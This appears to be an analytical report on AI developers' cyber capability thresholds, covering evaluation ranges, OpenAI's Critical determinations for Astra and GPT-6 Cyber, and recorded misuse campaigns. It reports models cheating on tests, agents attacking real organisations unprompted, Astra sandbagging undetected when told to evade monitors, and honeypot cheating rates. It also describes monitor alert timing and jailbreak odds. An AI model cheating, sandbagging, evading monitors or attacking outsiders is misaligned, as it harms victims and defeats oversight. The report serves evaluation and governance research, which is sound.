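The results are strong evidence that undefended ranges exaggerate a model's chances against an alert defender. The size of the effect is less certain. Most of the researchers work for two security companies, Alias Robotics and CYBER RANGES. The runs on the six- and 30-machine networks lasted only an hour, so an attacker with more time might have got further. In one defensive setup, the defending agent had full control over every machine, which few companies would give to an AI system.

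Both sides improve with each new model, which Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues consider an advantage because the test stays difficult. This is a drawback for a cyber threshold, because if attackers and defenders improve equally, the attacker's score does not change even though a firm with no AI defender is in more danger. A developer that uses such a range for its threshold should keep the defender fixed, or report results against both an old defender and a new one.

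### What a completed range shows

A complete run of "The Last Ones" is good evidence that a model can carry out many different steps in a row without help. Whether this ability meets a threshold depends on the target and the starting point.

| Threshold | What a complete run supports | What it does not test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | The model can automate an attack across a network | A reasonably hardened target; getting in |
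| OpenAI Critical, second clause | The model can pursue a goal through many steps | A hardened target; a new strategy |
| Meta Cyber 1 | The model can move between machines and steal data | A fully patched network; getting in; cost compared with black-market services |
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | The model can automate much of an intrusion | Whether the intrusion is destructive or hard to detect |
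| G42 | The model can automate an attack on an unsecured target | Whether the damage could be critical |

AISI's test matches G42's threshold most closely. For OpenAI's High level, a complete run is a good reason to look further, but OpenAI would still need a test on a protected network. A complete run is weak evidence for Meta's Cyber 1 and OpenAI's Critical level, because AISI deliberately made the network vulnerable.

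AISI considers Mythos Preview at least capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once it has access, but could not determine whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. *Section 3*, an online summary of Anthropic's own tests, reports that the first version of the model found no new exploit in a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. Astra's later success against a browser and an operating system suggests that models have improved at finding new exploits, but OpenAI has not shown Astra taking over a hardened company network from start to finish. The evidence in OpenAI's announcement supports the first clause of the Critical threshold, on zero-day exploits, much better than the second.

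The design of the range also makes the attack easier. Its builders arranged the weaknesses into a chain that leads to the database, so there is always a solution and always a reason to keep trying. A real network may contain no such path. An attacker on a real network also has to decide what is worth stealing and when to give up, while the range has a fixed goal.

Testers must also check how the model succeeded. AISI reports that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, for instance by exploiting the test environment instead of the intended target. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues saw agents look up published solutions. A criminal could still use a shortcut through a weakness that the test's builders had overlooked, but no published solution would exist for a real company. Open internet access also puts outsiders at risk. In a range test in July 2026, agents attacked real people and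 organisations without being asked to, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

### Why attackers might do better

A determined attacker could nevertheless do better than the range scores suggest, partly because the tests limited the number of tokens. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million, and AISI expects that a higher limit would have improved its results. A state or a wealthy criminal group could pay for more tokens.

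Attackers can also build better tools than the standard agent in AISI's test. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compared a single agent with several that worked separately and several that shared a communication channel. They used the shared channel for their most realistic networks because it let the agents coordinate across parts of the network. They also cite research in which attackers improved an agent's abilities by more than 40% within a fixed computing budget. In OpenAI's expert-led tests, Astra could use up to 64 sub-agents. OpenAI treats its evaluations as a lower bound on what the model can do.

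A person could also restart a stalled run. AISI counts an attack that stops at step 22 as incomplete, but a criminal who knows how to do step 23 can carry it out and hand control back to the model. A strict threshold excludes this kind of partial automation, and tests on a range without people cannot measure it. A model that can find zero-days might also skip several steps of the intended chain, although OpenAI and Irregular have mostly tested that skill on single products.

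Finally, a criminal does not need a high success rate. If a model completes an attack 30% of the time and the attempts are independent, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. A ransomware group can attack 100 poorly protected firms and collect from any 30 of them, whereas a spy who wants one company's designs may be discovered after the first failure.

The range scores probably understate the danger to a weakly protected firm, because an attacker may have more computing power, better tools and a person to help when the model gets stuck. For a firm that detects intruders quickly, the scores probably overstate it, since Astra still failed about half of Irregular's evasion tasks.

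## How a developer decides that a threshold has been crossed

A model crosses a threshold only when the developer formally decides that it has, a decision called a determination. Somebody at the company has to compare evidence, such as a working browser exploit or a high score on a cyber range, with wording such as "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI has published its procedure in some detail and applied it to several increasingly capable hacking models in 2026, so its decisions make the best case study.

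### From tests to a decision

The procedure starts with elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tries to approximate the full capability that the attacker in its threat model could extract from the model. Testers use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, with its strongest settings and the best available scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task). If OpenAI plans to release the weights, testers should train the model further first, since attackers could do the same.

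Refusals can badly distort results, because an automated test may record a refusal as a failure. When OpenAI measured how often its models complete advanced hacking requests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built from Sol for vetted security professionals, completed 95%. When testers cannot avoid refusals, they can count each one as a success to get an upper limit on the model's score. On one biology test, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, above the 80% that OpenAI treats as a warning sign.

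Every model covered by OpenAI's framework goes through automated tests. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score that OpenAI has chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability level. OpenAI can gather further evidence through what it calls deep dives, such as red-teaming, in which experts try to get the model to do dangerous work, or tests by outside organisations.

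OpenAI staff compile the results of the automated tests in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group either decides whether the model has reached the threshold or asks for a deep dive. A score above the indicative threshold isn't enough by itself, because the group also considers other evidence, including how reliable the test was. If the model has reached the threshold, staff write a second report on how it could cause severe harm in the planned release, which safeguards would prevent this, and how much risk would remain. The group then makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees the decision.

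Outsiders can influence the decision but have no vote. OpenAI commissions independent tests if it thinks a model needs them and a suitable tester is available. The advisory group can choose to ask independent experts for an opinion. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. This sounds weaker than the wording in version 2, though it may only mean that the group doesn't review minor decisions.

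### What to do with an uncertain result

When a model comes close to a threshold, a developer can require proof that the model has reached it or that it has not. The same evidence can lead to opposite decisions depending on which one the developer requires.

To rule a capability out, testers give the model a fair chance to show it and see whether it fails. But even a long run of failures leaves some room for doubt. If a model fails all of *n* similar tasks, its true success rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

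1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved none of the nine hardest challenges in a test by Irregular, an outside security lab. That result is compatible with a success rate of up to 28% on challenges of that kind. Lowering that upper limit to 3% would take about 100 failures in a row.

A developer that cannot rule a capability out can treat the threshold as reached. This precaution makes sense if missing a dangerous model would cost much more than adding unnecessary safeguards. Let *p* be the probability that the model has reached the threshold, *M* the cost of missing it and *N* the cost of unnecessary safeguards. Precaution then has the lower expected cost when

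*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *N*.

If missing a crossed threshold would do 50 times as much harm as acting unnecessarily, the developer should act once the probability that the threshold has been crossed exceeds about 2%. OpenAI has used the phrase "cannot rule out" without giving a probability, so an outsider cannot tell whether it means 2% or 40%.

Google DeepMind also sets early-warning levels below its thresholds, to give itself time to prepare. Suppose a company considers a threshold reached when a model completes 60% of a set of difficult attacks, and sets the warning at 40%. If each new model gains ten points, the warning comes two models before the threshold. But progress can be faster. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of the 226 challenges (15%) in FrontierCyber, Irregular's test of finding and exploiting flaws in real products, and that Astra solved 86 (38%). The two models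 were released less than two months apart. With a gain that large, a company could go from a model just below the warning level to one above the threshold in a single release.

OpenAI's framework deals with the same problem by requiring work on safeguards to begin once a model appears likely to reach a threshold, before any formal determination.

### From High to Critical at OpenAI

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High for hacking as a precaution. Its models' hacking ability had been rising quickly. Axios reported that scores on a capture-the-flag exercise rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. If OpenAI had waited for firm proof, it could have released a High model without the required safeguards. It later treated GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as High too.

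For GPT-5.6, released in July, ruling out Critical was the harder task. OpenAI relied mainly on VulnLMP, an internal test in which a model looks for vulnerabilities in widely used, hardened software over several days. GPT-5.6 Sol found credible flaws and in some cases gained partial control over the program, but it never built a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI thought the model was poor at judging which leads were worth pursuing. OpenAI took the result as evidence of High capability and against Critical, and applied the same conclusion to two smaller models in the family because they were less capable.

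This was a reasonable way to test the first clause of Critical, which requires zero-day exploits of every severity. But the conclusion depended heavily on what OpenAI counted. The model had failed to produce a *critical-severity* exploit for any of the tested projects in their standard configurations. That same month, OpenAI used it to build the 166 Linux root exploits. These results can be compatible because vendors usually give a lower rating to a flaw that an attacker needs an existing account to exploit.

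#### August 2026

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra. It cited internal tests from the previous few days and experts' assessments, but published no scores. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security controls, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and added protection against theft of the weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

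Three days later, OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber High. It said the model had improved on some specialised tasks, "but not sufficiently to reach our Critical threshold", and promised a system card later. However, OpenAI also reported using the model to find serious flaws in a browser engine, a mobile operating system, a database and an operating-system kernel. An attacker could chain some of these flaws together. OpenAI did not say how much its researchers had guided the work. Too much guidance would be a good reason to keep the model below Critical, so outsiders cannot check the decision without that information.

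By August 18, OpenAI had described the monitoring in more detail. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to confirm that the alert is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they cannot. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour after the first detection even if OpenAI met both targets. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

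#### The Critical rating and the release

On September 1, OpenAI determined that Astra was Critical. This time it published evidence: results on two versions of ExploitBench, and the browser and operating-system attacks from its expert-led tests. The system card, published on September 3, added more benchmark results and Irregular's findings.

OpenAI released Astra that day, with safeguards against both criminals and harmful actions by the model itself:

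- Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests in a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.
- For accounts that seem more dangerous, Astra refuses a wider range of hacking requests.
- A monitor checks the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and can stop a task.
- Only a small group of testers could use the advanced cyber functions at first, before a wider group of approved defenders.

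Refusals alone would not stop a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. OpenAI therefore also relies on classifiers outside the model, which the jailbreak test did not include. OpenAI acknowledged in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that the limits would also prevent some legitimate security work.

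Version 2 of the framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI paused some training and internal work in August and restarted its largest training run on August 28. Four days later, it announced both the Critical rating and its conclusion that the safeguards were sufficient, so the formal requirement to halt may never have applied. A less careful company could exploit this by postponing the Critical determination until it is ready to release the model. OpenAI did act on its suspicion 25 days before the determination, although it was also responding to the break-in at Hugging Face.

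#### GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber as Critical on November 5. The rating was almost inevitable, because OpenAI had made the model by training Astra to be better at hacking. Help Net Security reports that the model outperformed Astra on most cybersecurity tasks, even when tasks that Astra refused were excluded. The published evidence consisted of benchmark scores and the flaws that OpenAI's researchers had found in Firefox and Linux.

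The two Critical models have very different safeguards. OpenAI relies heavily on refusals for Astra because most people can use it. GPT-6 Cyber has to carry out dangerous requests to be useful to its customers, so OpenAI relies more on controlling who can use it. International Business Times reports that requests must by default come from approved networks and that OpenAI checks whether the model's behaviour matches what the user is authorised to do. OpenAI also limits requests that could severely harm critical infrastructure.

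Stein-Perlman's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected in 2025 that it was very unclear how much assurance safeguards against misuse had to provide. The 2026 decisions show which safeguards OpenAI accepted, but not how many failures it would have tolerated.

### The missing score

The ExploitGym benchmark provides the easiest comparison between models above and below the threshold. In each of its 869 challenges, the model receives a known flaw and must produce an exploit that runs code on a remote target. The scores come from Help Net Security, The Insider and Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*.

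| Model | OpenAI's rating | ExploitGym score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-Cyber (June 2026) | Below Critical | 39.5%, apparently with an earlier set-up |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | High | 32.1% |
| Astra | Critical | 42.4% |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Critical | 48.5% |

If each score covers the full ExploitGym benchmark, GPT-5.6 Cyber solved about 279 challenges, Astra 368 and GPT-6 Cyber 421. A cutoff of 35% or 40% would separate the last three models correctly, but OpenAI never set one. In July, OpenAI listed ExploitGym as "informational", among several tests that had no High or Critical threshold. In September, it used ExploitGym as evidence about Astra, again without giving a cutoff.

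The June result shows why drawing a line afterwards would be risky. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored higher in June than GPT-5.6 Cyber's 32.1%, but in August OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Cyber did better than GPT-5.5-Cyber on a new internal version of the test. If the 32.1% comes from that version, GPT-5.5-Cyber's score must have fallen by more than seven points when the set-up changed. That is a large drop compared with the gap between GPT-5.6 Cyber and Astra, which is only about ten points.

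Irregular's results changed between system cards too. In July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges, or 10%. In September the figure for the same model was 34 of 226, or 15%. Direct comparisons within the September card are safer, and they show a large difference:

| Test in the Astra system card | GPT-5.6 Sol, rated High | Astra, rated Critical |
|---|---|---|
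| FrontierCyber | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Sandbox Bench: break out of software like that used in OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| SRE-Bench: analyse programs without their source code | 68.7% | 99.2% |

These results are good evidence that Astra is much better at hacking than its predecessor. They don't show that the threshold lies between the two models, because OpenAI published no threshold score for any of these tests. OpenAI did publish an indicative threshold for a virology test in the same system card. It was 31%, based on the score of an expert at about the 80th percentile, and Astra scored 56%.

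For hacking, OpenAI seems to have relied on whether a model could build a complete exploit. GPT-5.6 Sol never turned its findings into one in VulnLMP, while Astra built complete exploits for a browser and an operating system in the expert-led tests. This is a sensible dividing line, and it is closer to the wording of Critical than any percentage. But OpenAI had retired VulnLMP by the time it published Astra's results, so readers cannot compare the two models on the one test that OpenAI had linked to Critical. The published findings for GPT-5.6-Cyber also fit this dividing line poorly, unless human guidance explains them.

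### Saturated tests and models that recognise them

A test is saturated when models score so highly that it can no longer distinguish between them. OpenAI built its internal capture-the-flag set from 63 challenges that GPT-5.3-Codex rarely solved, even with a large computing budget. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol was scoring 96.7%. Such a score supports a High rating but cannot help distinguish High from Critical. OpenAI retired the set and CVE-Bench in September. One replacement, SRE-Bench, was nearly saturated when OpenAI first reported it, with Astra solving 99.2% of the tasks at least once in four attempts.

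A perfect score can also come partly from memory. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled and used a different old flaw. On OpenAI's version of the benchmark with newer flaws, Astra's score fell from 100% to 39%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on a technology company's blog. The newer flaws may also be harder, so memory may not explain the whole drop.

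Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection. This shows that OpenAI might not notice if a model hid its abilities, but Astra was following OpenAI's instructions, so the result does not show that it hides them of its own accord.

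Deliberate underperformance weakens a decision that a model is below a threshold much more than a decision that it is above one, because a model cannot fake a working exploit if testers check for shortcuts. On ExploitGym, a second AI system checks that the model used the intended flaw. Under the framework, a developer can respond to deliberate underperformance by finding a better way to elicit the model's abilities or by assuming a cautious upper limit on them.

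Tests of safeguards are more vulnerable to models recognising that they are being tested. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built "honeypot" tests, which give a model very hard tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that GPT-6 Cyber stayed within bounds 99.93% of the time, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. These figures are encouraging, but a model may behave well in a honeypot because it recognises the test. On September 9, OpenAI added a warning to Astra's system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

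### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Mythos Preview would have been hard to rate under OpenAI's definition of Critical. Its browser and FreeBSD exploits would support a Critical rating, but its first version failed to find a new exploit in an up-to-date sandbox. That failure would count against the rating, much as the failures in VulnLMP did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic has not always tied cyber capability to a named level. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared the frameworks of 2025 and found that version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy set formal thresholds only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for automated AI research. A company can still restrict a model that can hack without setting such a threshold. International Business Times reports that Anthropic's Glasswing programme gives vetted users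 access to capabilities that its public models might block. This may protect the public as well as a formal threshold would, but outsiders have no definition to check the restriction against.

Google DeepMind's cyber threshold describes only harm, so a model that reaches an early-warning level on a test of hacking skills needs closer study but has not necessarily reached the threshold. The Future of Life Institute notes that Google identifies its thresholds through "ongoing analysis" of each risk but does not give the details in its framework. A published warning score would therefore help outsiders follow the early part of Google's decision more than the final part.

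### Self-assessment and outside checks

OpenAI chose the tests for Astra, ran most of them, interpreted the results and decided whether it could sell the model. A company in this position may set the threshold too high or stop looking for dangerous abilities too soon.

Irregular's outside assessment of Astra was more cautious than OpenAI's own rating. Irregular concluded that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no success against fully hardened targets. OpenAI had evidence from its own tests that Irregular may not have had, and it chose the higher level, Critical. This counts against the suspicion that OpenAI will always understate a model's abilities. But a Critical rating also advertises the model's skill, which may help sell it to security teams.

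The amount of outside evidence varies by model. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol includes cyber tests by Irregular and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI reached much the same conclusion as it had about Mythos Preview, and warned that real networks are larger and more complex than its test environments. The cyber section of Astra's card includes outside results only from Irregular, although Astra received a higher rating than Sol.

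Outside tests help most if the testers have a version of the model without safeguards, enough time and computing power, and the freedom to publish an unwelcome result. They can then find abilities that the company has missed. But they cannot check whether the company has applied its threshold correctly unless they know where the company set it.

### The case for judgement over fixed scores

Developers have good reasons not to base this decision on a single score. If OpenAI had set the Critical threshold at 90% on ExploitBench, Astra would have crossed it partly by remembering old flaws. Astra would have stayed below a threshold of 50% on the newer version, even though it broke into a hardened browser. A company that replaces its tests every few months would also have to keep choosing new threshold scores, often before it knows what they mean.

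Some numerical thresholds are easy to measure but reveal little about how dangerous a model is. xAI's 2025 framework required models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI's numerical thresholds were not tied to any specific threat scenario. It also noted that Anthropic preferred affirmative cases, in which the company argues from all the evidence that a model is safe enough, because they are more flexible than a fixed set of tests approved by its board.

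The institute mainly criticises OpenAI and Anthropic for not clearly mapping their thresholds to particular tests or scores. This criticism is still fair for OpenAI's Critical level for hacking. A company that relies on judgement can discount a test because it is misleading or because it is inconvenient, and an outsider may be unable to tell which.

OpenAI's biology tests suggest a workable compromise between relying on scores and relying on judgement. After OpenAI adjusted for refusals, Astra exceeded the indicative threshold on three of the four tests for High. OpenAI suspected that two of the tests were saturated, but treated the model as High as a precaution. Because OpenAI published the scores and thresholds together, readers can see where it used its judgement and disagree with it.

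## Whether the thresholds match threat models and recorded attacks

Jackson and colleagues suspect that many thresholds are set in the wrong place, which can happen even when a developer publishes a score for every test and applies its threshold consistently. They write that industry thresholds "typically lack grounding in specific threat models". In their view, many also depend entirely on capability tests or a few narrow scenarios, and are only weakly linked to evidence. They call government thresholds vague or high-level.

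These complaints are separate, because a developer might describe in great detail an attack that nobody has tried, or know last year's attacks thoroughly without writing down which of them its threshold should cover.

### What a threat model contains

A threat model is a stated account of who attacks what, by which steps, with what resources and with what harm. The Frontier Model Forum lists seven parts of the work:

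1. Break the attack into steps, using an existing scheme such as MITRE ATT&CK.
2. Write down the assumptions, including the tools, skills and resources that the attack needs and how capable the attackers are.
3. Start from the worst outcomes and work out scenarios, each with an attacker, vulnerabilities, techniques, stages and an estimated impact.
4. Find the bottlenecks, the steps where attackers most often get stuck and where a model would help most.
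5. Use data from real incidents to identify likely targets and weaknesses.
6. Consider linking each threat model to particular tests.
7. Update everything as attackers change their methods.

For the engineering-firm case, a threat model might describe five criminals who can run other people's exploits but can't write their own. They have a month and $10,000, they want the drawings of a firm that patches slowly, and they hope for a ransom of $200,000. Their obvious bottleneck is turning the published flaw into a working exploit, so a developer would know to test that skill. A phrase such as "sophisticated cyberattack" is too vague to identify which skill to test.

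The table shows how the published thresholds score on the five parts of the definition. For each part, a threshold gets one point if its wording is specific enough to build a scenario around, half a point if it gives only a general indication, and no points if it does not mention the part. Meta's scenarios count as part of its thresholds. Microsoft's two lower levels are left out because they do not describe severe attacks.

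| Threshold | Attacker | Target | Route | Resources | Harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Cyber 1 (company network) | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 | 3½ |
| Magic Critical | 1 | ½ | 0 | 1 | ½ | 3 |
| Meta Cyber 3 (scams) | 0 | ½ | 1 | ½ | ½ | 2½ |
| Meta Cyber 2 (zero-days) | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 2 |
| Microsoft High | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 | ½ | 2 |
| Microsoft Critical | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 | 2 |
| OpenAI Critical | 0 | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1½ |
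| Amazon Critical | 1 | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 | 1½ |
| OpenAI High | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| G42 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |

Meta's scenario for a company network scores highest. It describes a well-protected company, the techniques the intruder chains together, and the resulting theft or ransom, but not the intruder. Magic specifies its undergraduate's time and budget, but does not explain how they would break critical infrastructure. Google's single sentence gets half a point for mentioning harm "at severe scale". Some of these scores are debatable. Magic would tie with Meta if "breaking critical infrastructure" counted as a specific enough harm.

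The average is 1.75 out of 5, so "typically" seems fair. The attacker is missing most often, from eight of the twelve thresholds. This is a serious gap because different attackers face different bottlenecks. The five criminals may be unable to write an exploit, while a state agency with its own exploit writers may lack the people to run 50 intrusions at once.

### The reply that the threat models are elsewhere

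A developer could answer that a threshold is only a summary, and that the threat model behind it is in other documents, some of them private. Some evidence supports this. OpenAI writes in its Preparedness Framework that it evaluates the likelihood of severe harm "using threat models that take our safeguards into account". TechRadar's *OpenAI admits new models likely to pose 'high' cybersecurity risk* quotes the company as saying that threat modelling identifies how attackers could use AI, where different attackers face bottlenecks and how models might help them. The Frontier Model Forum reports that several firms have made such modelling part of their risk management.

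The public documents only partly support this reply. OpenAI's framework illustrates the Critical level with a lone attacker who uses exploits against military or industrial systems. Counting this example would add half a point each for attacker and harm, raising OpenAI's Critical score from 1½ to 2½. But when OpenAI rated Astra Critical, it described the misuse it wanted to prevent by repeating the threshold and adding only the words "malicious actors", who would exploit unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or carry out entire attacks on hardened targets.

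Much of OpenAI's threat modeling also happens after its advisory group has decided that a model has reached a threshold. Staff then write a report on how the model could cause severe harm. The report helps the company choose safeguards, but it can't explain why the threshold is where it is.

Developers have good reason to keep some of their threat modelling private, because a ranked list of the steps at which a model helps most would be useful to a criminal. But Meta published the victims, routes and goals in its threat model without telling criminals anything they did not know, so secrecy is a weak reason for leaving out the attacker or the harm. Google and G42 may have thorough private threat models, but outsiders can't tell, or check whether a new model or a new kind of attack has made them out of date.

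### What attackers have done with AI

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes an extortion campaign that a criminal ran through Claude Code. In Jackson and colleagues' summary, the criminal had limited technical skill and gave the agent some preferences and a cover story. The agent scanned thousands of remote-access gateways, broke into company networks, collected passwords, wrote malware and stole data. It also drafted ransom notes, with demands of up to $500,000. The campaign hit 17 organisations in a month.

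The GTG-1002 espionage campaign became public in November 2025. By Anthropic's account, a Chinese state-sponsored group ran it and AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) explains that the group connected Claude Code to open-source security-testing tools and let it run them. The group used 30 techniques in the ATT&CK catalogue, about as many as each of dozens of attackers the paper rates as medium risk. Unlike them, it had built software that let the model choose and link the steps of an attack by itself.

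Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including these:

- A Russian-speaking espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its agents watched for security products that detected its malware, and rebuilt the malware until they no longer did.
- Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of links to ShinyHunters, a data-theft collective, went from one stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another case they broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers.
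- A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about 50 organisations. Its agents also searched security products for flaws, even while their owners were away, and found several that nobody had known about.
- A lone French-speaking activist got inside at least 14 of 42 target organisations. The activist's usual way in was a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software.

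One way to compare this record with the thresholds is to imagine a model that can do only what the AI did in one of these attacks. The table shows the threshold such a model would come closest to meeting and one it would probably miss.

| Attack | Closest threshold | One it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion of 17 organisations | Microsoft High: a low-skilled attacker disrupted many victims | Amazon Critical: the accounts mention no new vulnerability |
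| GTG-1002 | OpenAI High: AI did most of the work that limits scale | Meta Cyber 1: people still did 10–20% of the work |
| Russian-speaking group | OpenAI High: agents automated phishing and the repair of malware | Meta Cyber 1: people directed the intrusions |
| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | G42: agents automated theft from poorly secured targets | Amazon Critical: most break-ins began with stolen credentials |
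| Chinese-speaking group | Amazon Critical: students found new flaws and automated the work on exploits | OpenAI Critical: no evidence of exploits for "many" hardened systems |
| Lone activist | Amazon Critical, if the WordPress flaw was "high-value" | Meta Cyber 2: no sign that experts would have needed a month |

OpenAI's High level would cover several of these attacks because its criterion, "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", is broad. Meta's Cyber 1 has the most complete threat model, but it matches none of the attacks because, as far as the accounts show, no attacker used a model to take over a fully patched company's network without human direction.

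The Chinese-speaking group matches Amazon's threshold surprisingly well, including the undergraduate level of skill. The match is imperfect because one of the students had interned at a security company and Anthropic has not measured what the group could have done without Claude. But the group used ordinary Claude models, as did everyone else in the cyber cases. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models.

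#### What the counts show

Individual cases reach the public because they are unusual. Guru and colleagues studied a broader set of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched each account's activity to the ATT&CK catalogue.

| What the account holder used AI for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware | 67% |
| Hiding or disguising files and code | 65% |
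| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 56% |
| Disabling or weakening defences | 55% |
| Moving between machines inside a network | 6.5% |

Most of these people used AI to prepare an attack or to avoid detection. Few used it for lateral movement, which means moving through a victim's network. Cyber ranges test this skill, and Meta's first threshold requires it. Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score out of 100, and the 54 accounts that used AI for lateral movement averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

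Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Phishing and the development of attack tools became less common uses of AI, while searching for accounts inside a network and automated data theft became more common. Attackers seem to be moving towards the multi-stage operations that several thresholds describe.

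The numbers cover only one company's models and only those banned accounts about which Anthropic had enough detail, so they can't show how common each method is among all cyberattacks. They leave out skilled attackers who hide well or who run an open model on their own machines.

Anthropic reports that attackers in the 2026 cases used familiar methods: stolen credentials, unpatched devices, exposed services, phishing and SQL injection (entering commands into a website so that its database runs them). It also reports that no operation depended on an entirely novel technique. The students and the activist did find new flaws, but an attacker can exploit a new flaw in a familiar way. The record therefore gives some support to thresholds on unknown vulnerabilities, but much less to the OpenAI and Microsoft clauses that require new attack strategies.

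Other organisations' reports support the same conclusion but contain less detail. Google's researchers, who looked only at vulnerabilities, attributed most of the growth in exploitation to flaws that were already public. Jackson and colleagues cite warnings from the FBI, Europol and the European Union's cybersecurity agency about criminals who use AI for malware, fraud, social engineering and vulnerability research. In November 2026 OpenAI reported more attempts to misuse its models, including by malicious hackers, according to Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, which gave no figures.

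### Phishing and fraud

A criminal who can persuade an employee to hand over a password does not need a zero-day. In the Russian-speaking group's main phishing method, victims approved the attacker's access through their email's genuine sign-in process, so installing every patch would not have stopped it. AI agents researched and registered the web addresses, set up the servers, sent the messages and watched for victims who responded. The human operator intervened mostly to adjust the agents' instructions.

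Microsoft is the only developer whose threshold mentions phishing, but a model that runs a whole phishing campaign and quietly copies a ministry's email would be hard to place on its scale. The Medium level covers only partial automation of separate tasks, such as choosing targets and planning, "but not execution", so the model would exceed it. Yet the model may not reach the High level, which requires highly disruptive or destructive attacks.

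Fraud matches most of the thresholds even less closely. Anthropic (2025) lists a chatbot for romance scams, a shop for stolen payment cards and a service that creates false identities. In the 2026 cases, criminals used Claude to build a network of fake dating apps. Jackson and colleagues also describe North Koreans with minimal coding ability who used AI to keep engineering jobs at large American companies. They did not need to break into any systems, because their employers gave them logins.

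Even Meta's Cyber 3, the only threshold for scams, would not cover the North Korean scheme, because people held the jobs and Meta requires the model to run the whole scam. Meta evidently thinks that enough automated scams could add up to widespread economic damage. Other developers might say that banks, employers and the police are better placed to deal with fraud, and that one scam is never a catastrophe. Meta's view seems at least as reasonable, because a scammer who builds trust over several weeks has to spend many hours on each victim, and a model removes most of that work.

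### Familiar methods and extreme harm

Jackson and colleagues object that the thresholds focus too much on novel capabilities. They cite Meta's threshold of a fully automated takeover of a well-protected company, which they call a low-probability, high-impact event. They fear that developers who watch for such events will miss how AI changes common techniques, and that many small changes could tip the balance between attack and defence.

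This objection is in tension with Jackson and colleagues' complaint about missing threat models, because their example of excessive novelty is Meta's threat model, the fullest any developer gives. But any scenario will be too narrow if it is the only one. They recommend linking each element of a threshold to several scenarios, which would let a developer keep Meta's and add attacks like those by ShinyHunters.

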